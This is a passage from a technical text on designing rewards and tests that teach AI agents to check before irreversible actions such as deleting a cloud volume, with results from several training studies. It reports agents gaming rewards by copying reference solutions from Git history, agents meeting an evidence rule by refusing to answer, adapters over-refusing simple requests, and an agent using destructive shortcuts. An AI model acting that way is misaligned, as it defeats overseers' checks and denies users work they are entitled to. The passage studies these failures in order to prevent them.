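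Planted faults reveal weak rules, but not a missing check that nobody thought of. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* describes DECLARE as "open", meaning that it allows whatever the rules don't forbid. Agent-C and AgentLTL work the same way. Suppose v1 is the detached volume that Railway leaves behind after a customer restores a backup. No service uses it, so an agent that inspects and then deletes it passes all four rules, even though the deletion destroys the newest backups in the project.

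A developer can have the gate refuse any irreversible call that no rule covers, instead of allowing it by default. That would stop an agent from using a destructive command that the rule writers overlooked. It wouldn't save the backups, because the rules cover deleting a volume but omit one of the checks it needs.

Finding a check that is missing from the list takes someone who hasn't seen the list. Lin and colleagues had two people write down, for each of 120 cases, what an agent would need to know before acting, and only then compare their answers with the benchmark's requirements. A company could do the same for its few irreversible commands. It could ask the engineer who restores backups and the accountant who runs the year-end reports what they would want to know before anyone deleted a volume, and turn each new answer into a rule.

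## Training agents to check first

Training changes the model itself, so it can make an agent less likely to propose a bad deletion. A gate can stop such a deletion and a trace can reveal it, but the agent may be just as likely to propose another. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Whether the agent learns to check first depends on what the program rewards.

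### Four rewards for the same deletion

Suppose an agent trains on many volumes like "data-old". As before, deleting an unused volume gains 10, deleting one that a live service uses loses 1,000, and inspecting a volume loses 0.01. The training program could reward the outcome alone, the outcome minus the loss from inspections, following a rule to inspect before deleting, or coverage, which is the share of listed facts that the agent found out. Here the only listed fact is whether a service uses the volume. The table gives the rewards when nothing uses the volume.

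| What the agent does | Outcome | Outcome less cost | Rule of order | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects, then deletes only if nothing uses the volume | 10 | 9.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes without inspecting | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspects, then deletes whatever the result | 10 | 9.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Inspects, but never deletes | 0 | −0.01 | 1 | 1 |

None of these rewards scores the sensible plan above every other plan. A reward for the outcome gives a lucky agent the same score as a careful one, and an agent may earn it without doing the task. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes training runs in which coding agents found the reference solution in a project's Git history or downloaded the finished source code from GitHub. An agent can earn the other two rewards, for order and for coverage, by inspecting the volume and ignoring the result, or by never deleting anything.

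Subtracting a penalty for each check ranks the plans correctly on average. If one volume in 200 is in use, inspecting and acting on the result earns 9.94 per volume, deleting without inspecting earns 4.95, and inspecting but ignoring the result earns 4.94. But the training algorithm may not optimise the average reward. Several of the studies in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts each task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts. *Look Before You Leap: Autonomous Exploration for LLM Agents* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

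That division removes the size of the loss. Suppose half the attempts follow the sensible plan and half delete without inspecting. If nothing uses the volume, the unchecked deletions score 10 and the others 9.99, which become +1 and −1. If a service uses it, the unchecked deletions score −1,000 and the others −0.01, which become −1 and +1. Losing a database therefore counts for no more than saving a hundredth of a point. With one volume in 200 in use, training favors skipping the check on 199 tasks for every one where it favors checking, even though checking gains an average of 5.0 points per task.

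Removing the penalty for checking would avoid this, because checking and not checking would then earn the same reward on the 199 tasks. But the agent would have no reason to avoid useless checks, and it would learn to check from only one task in 200.

### Making the cost of a check count

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether a language model checks less when each check reduces its reward more. They began with a variant of the Pandora's box problem in which one of three boxes holds a prize of 1. The agent can verify a box, which reveals whether it holds the prize, or commit to one and end the game. Each verification multiplies the final reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The model, Qwen3-8B, played 100 games without training for the task.

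| Setting | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities hidden, no reasoning before each move | 11% | 0.441 |
| Probabilities hidden, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities stated, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities stated, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best possible policy | 100% | 0.649 |

In one game, the boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and the discount was 0.2. Committing to the 68% box at once was worth 0.68, while verifying it first was worth only 0.192. With reasoning and the stated probabilities, the model committed at once. Without reasoning, it verified the 4% box, then the 68% box, and finally chose the remaining one for a reward of 0.04.

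The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the best policy uses probabilities that the model couldn't know when they were hidden. Still, the result shows that a small model can weigh the benefits of a check against its drawbacks if it has the numbers and time to reason.

The paper's main text gives a faulty rule for the best policy. It tells the agent to commit if the most likely box has a probability above the discount, and otherwise to verify that box. Suppose the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and the discount is 0.35. The rule calls for verifying, since 0.34 is below 0.35. But committing at once is worth 0.34, while verifying first is worth

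0.35 × (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.5) = 0.2345

The 0.5 is the chance of guessing correctly between the two boxes that remain if the first is empty. The paper's appendix gives the correct rule, which compares the two values directly: commit if *q* ≥ γ(*q* + (1 − *q*)*V*), where *q* is the probability of the most likely box, γ the discount, and *V* the value of continuing with the other boxes. Ding and colleagues scored the games against the appendix's rule, so the faulty rule doesn't affect the 94% figure. The faulty rule can only lead to too much checking, because an agent that verifies can never earn more than the discount.

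Their file-reading task did involve training. The agent had to answer a question about a data file without knowing which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used, or whether to skip the first row. It could test each of these or run code based on a guess. Both tests and code runs reduced the reward, and the relative size of the two penalties varied. The file's name gave hints about its format. A separate small model turned these hints into probabilities, and its best guess was right 67% of the time.

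| Agent | Tests per task | Code runs per task | Correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The agent trained without probabilities always ran a test before its first piece of code, whatever the relative penalty. The untrained agent had the same habit. Training reduced the number of tests but didn't teach the agent when to skip them altogether, even though every test lowered the reward and the training data contained the link between names and formats.

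Stating the probabilities raised the trained agent's reward by 0.022 when the penalty for a code run was half that for a test, and by 0.012 when the penalties were equal. When the penalty for a code run was two or four times that for a test, the difference wasn't significant, probably because testing first is usually right in those cases anyway. A deletion is like a code run with a high penalty, so an agent that always checks first loses little. But the task is a poor model of a deletion in one respect, because an agent that ran code based on a wrong guess lost only part of the reward and could try again.

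The probabilities also have to be reasonably good. The reward was 0.259 without any probabilities, 0.251 with uninformative ones and 0.203 with confidently wrong ones. A model's own confidence may be a bad source. In a question-answering task, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.618. Adjusting it with results from earlier questions reduced the error to 0.029. For "data-old", the agent should likewise base its estimate on the company's records of how many such volumes turned out to be in use, rather than on its own impression.

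### Rewarding the right order

The AgentLTL compliance score, which measures the weighted share of rules a trace obeys, can serve as a reward. Elkoussy and Perez used it to train the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 short tasks with arithmetic tools. Half the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer, and a quarter from how closely the trace matched a model solution.

| Test tasks | Number | Correct answers, before and after | Compliance, before and after |
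|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns, new numbers | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
| Patterns absent from training | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Familiar patterns, new tool names | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

On patterns absent from training, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points and compliance by 17.5, so the model had evidently learned more than a few fixed sequences of tool names. On the full benchmark, it stopped cycling through tools without making progress, and its average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

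The trained model got 15 more of the 39 tasks with new patterns right than the untrained model did. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of rewarding compliance from the effects of rewarding correct answers or practising with the tools. A model rewarded only for correct answers would be a better comparison.

The reward for matching a model solution could also discourage useful checks. It equals e^(−*d*), where *d* counts the differences between the agent's trace and the model solution, and an added call counts as 1. One extra inspection in an otherwise perfect trace therefore lowers this term from 1 to 0.37 and the total reward by about 0.16. This penalty is reasonable when a program has worked out exactly which calls the task needs, but on a live system the model solution may omit an important inspection.

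Elkoussy and Perez also found that agents can comply with a rule about evidence by refusing to answer. In a separate experiment, agents answered questions about software projects under a rule that every file or function named in the answer must have appeared in a tool's result. A refusal obeys this rule because it names no files or functions. When the prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from evidence or refuse, its share of correct answers that obeyed the rule rose from 0 to 3.4%, while its share of incorrect answers that obeyed it rose from 1.6 to 9.7%. Most of the additional compliance came from refusals. The experiment changed the prompt rather than the training, but training with a reward based on the same rule would reward the same refusals.

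### Rewarding exploration

Ye, Shi and colleagues reward an agent for finding out about its surroundings before it has a task. For each simulated environment, they list checkpoints, such as places the agent can reach, important objects, and what the agent can do with them. The reward is

coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints

The models had up to 100 steps to explore ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game of collecting and combining materials. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the checkpoints on average. After training that rewarded only completed tasks, it found 18.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% without any such training, so low coverage isn't common to all language models.

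The researchers then mixed the two kinds of training, with five task attempts for every exploration attempt. The table shows the share of tasks Qwen3-4B completed, averaged over the three environments, with and without exploring before each task.

| Training | Started the task at once | Explored first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
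| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training on both gave the best results, and it helped even when the agent got no separate period to explore. Among failed attempts, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and that of actions that sought information rose from 1.0% to 7.5%. But exploring first didn't help the agent trained only on tasks, and another agent performed worse with notes from only ten steps of exploration than with no notes.

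Coverage is a crude reward for an agent that can delete things. Every checkpoint counts equally, so an agent that finds nine of ten facts scores 0.9 even if the one it missed is whether customers use the volume. The reward also has no penalty for pointless reads or for damage. In these environments an agent has to try things to find out what they do, which is harmless in a simulated kitchen but not in a cloud project. A safer version would count only facts that bear on a pending decision, and would give no credit for those learned through writes. Someone would still have to list those facts, and the agent would get no reward for finding one that nobody listed.

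### Teaching confirmation by example

A developer can also train a model to imitate examples of correct behaviour. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses examples from a simulated office assistant with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and tasks. In these examples, the assistant reads a record before changing it and asks the user before any destructive call, such as sending an email or deleting an event. Kovalenko and Redchych added public examples of tool use and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model.

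On 498 similar office tasks, the untrained Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. The first adapter made none and completed at least 99% of the tasks. The researchers then gave the model tools for an online shop, which had not appeared in training. The model had to confirm before paying, cancelling an order or requesting a refund.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks | Shop tasks completed |
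|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7 | 74.4% |
| Trained on correct examples | 24 | 82.6% |
| Same, with effect labels and some renamed tools | 19 | 83.9% |
| Same, with examples of declining when a tool is missing | 42 | 77.9% |
| Same, with examples of declining when no offered tool fits | 64 | 73.9% |
| Trained on correct examples, then on pairs of good and bad replies | 5 | 67.1% |

The adapter had learned to confirm before using particular tools, not before destructive calls in general. On the shop tasks it completed more of the work but was less careful than the untrained model. The habit of reading first didn't carry over either. One task required the agent to read an order before changing its delivery address, and success fell from 88% to between 38 and 45% because the adapters skipped the read.

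Unconfirmed calls also rose in three other small models, from one or two each before training to between 6 and 45 after it. The low starting counts are weak evidence of caution, however, because these models completed at most 14% of the shop tasks before training and so had fewer chances to do harm.

Attempts to fix the problem had side effects. Effect labels and varied tool names may have helped a little, but the drop from 24 to 19 is too small to be sure. Examples of declining made the model skip confirmations more often. Training on pairs of good and bad replies produced the most careful version, but it also completed the fewest tasks. No version learned to ask which contact the user meant when two had the same name. The training examples never included this situation.

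Training for caution can also stop an agent from acting when it should. Some of the public examples contained stock refusals, such as the assistant saying it lacks access to a tool, and the first adapter copied them. Its results on the office tasks had looked nearly perfect, but on the Berkeley leaderboard it answered 374 of 400 simple programming-function requests without making a call. The untrained model made a call every time.

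### Choosing a model by its leaderboard score

The leaderboard also penalised the behaviour that the adapters were meant to learn. In their later paper on its multi-turn test, Kovalenko and Redchych report that an adapter trained to confirm before destructive calls lost about 1.5 points by doing so, because the test's scripted user never answers. The main adapter still scored higher overall than the untrained model (26.6 against 21.9) because training helped it in other ways.

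Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. A version that confirms deletions starts 1.5 points behind an otherwise identical one that doesn't ask. On 800 conversations, that is a difference of about 12 conversations, which chance could easily outweigh in a single comparison. But the penalty always favours the version that doesn't ask, so repeated selection will tend to remove the habit of confirming, even if nobody wants that.

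The same score also missed that the adapters made two to four times as many extra writes on the leaderboard's simulated services, because the official checker ignores extra writes. A developer who wants an agent that checks first should therefore compare versions using tests where a simulated user answers questions and unrequested writes count against the agent. The tests should also include tools that the model hasn't trained on, since the office tasks alone didn't reveal the problems in the shop.

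### Published guidance for developers

Some published guidance addresses destructive actions through instructions rather than training. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a prompt under which an agent may edit files and run tests freely but must ask before steps that are hard to reverse, affect shared systems or are visible to others. Examples in the prompt include deleting branches, dropping database tables and sending messages. Under the prompt, approval for one action doesn't extend to others, and an agent facing an obstacle should not use "destructive actions as a shortcut", as the PocketOS agent did.

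Such a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but a developer can turn each instruction into training tasks. In one task, a user could approve deleting one volume, and the agent could then find a second one with a similar name.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, treats it as essential to train agents on an isolated copy of a website or a simulated service, never on the live system. An agent that learns by trial and error will try actions nobody expected, possibly thousands of times. The guide allows irreversible actions only in production, with limits on scope and rate, and requires a person to confirm the risky ones.

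### A training design for the storage volume

An agent can't learn to be careful with irreversible steps if its training environment undoes them. The design below keeps the agent away from live systems but makes losses last until the end of each episode (one attempt at a task). It combines ideas from the experiments above and has not been tested as a whole.

The agent works in a simulated cloud project where a deleted volume stays deleted. The episode continues after the deletion, so that any service that needed the volume stops working and its customers' requests fail. The agent can't end the episode early to avoid the loss, and the program resets the project only after calculating the reward.

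To keep luck from affecting the reward, the program runs each attempt in two versions of the project. They look identical until the agent checks, but a live service uses the volume in only one of them. The program uses the same random choices in both, so the agent behaves identically until a check gives it different information. The reward is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each version is. With the earlier figures for "data-old", each attempt then gets the average reward for its plan: 9.94 for the sensible plan, 4.95 for deleting without inspecting, 4.94 for inspecting but ignoring the result, and −0.01 for inspecting but never deleting.

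The sensible plan now earns the highest reward in every task, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer teaches the agent to prefer a worse one. An agent that inspects and then ignores the result earns less than one that doesn't inspect. The program also doesn't need hundreds of harmless volumes for each dangerous one, because every task contains both possibilities in the right proportion.

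The results of checks should vary in ways that call for different responses, and some tasks should make checking a waste.

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A volume called "data-old" is in use, while one called "bookings-live" is not | Rely on the inspection, not the name |
| No service uses the volume, but it holds the newest backups | Look for other uses of the data before deleting |
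| The inspection fails or gives an unclear answer | Try another check, or leave the volume and ask |
| A service attaches to the volume while the agent waits for a reply | Inspect again just before deleting |
| The agent created the volume a minute ago, left it empty and gave no one else access | Delete without checking |
| A complete copy exists, and the only remaining check costs more than it could save | Delete without the check |

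Tasks where checking is wasteful are needed because without them an agent could earn a high reward by running every check every time. The prompts for these tasks should state the relevant probabilities and losses, and training should vary them so that the agent learns to compare the value of a check with the penalty for running it. For example, asking a colleague might carry a penalty of 6, while a perfect answer might be worth 5 in one task and 50 in another.

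The tools need to vary too. If the agent always deletes volumes with the same command, it may learn to be careful only with that command, as the adapters did in the office. Some tasks could involve dropping a database table, cancelling a booking or overwriting a file, using tools with different names and different ways to inspect the object first.

After training, the developer should test the agent on services it has never used, and separately count irreversible steps taken without a necessary check and checks that could not have changed the decision. A combined score could hide an increase in one if the other fell. The developer should also replay some of the runs with the check's result reversed, to see whether the result affects what the agent does. An agent that passes will still have learned only about the losses in the simulation. For example, if no simulated accounting job ever needs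 an old volume in January, the training won't teach the agent to ask about one.
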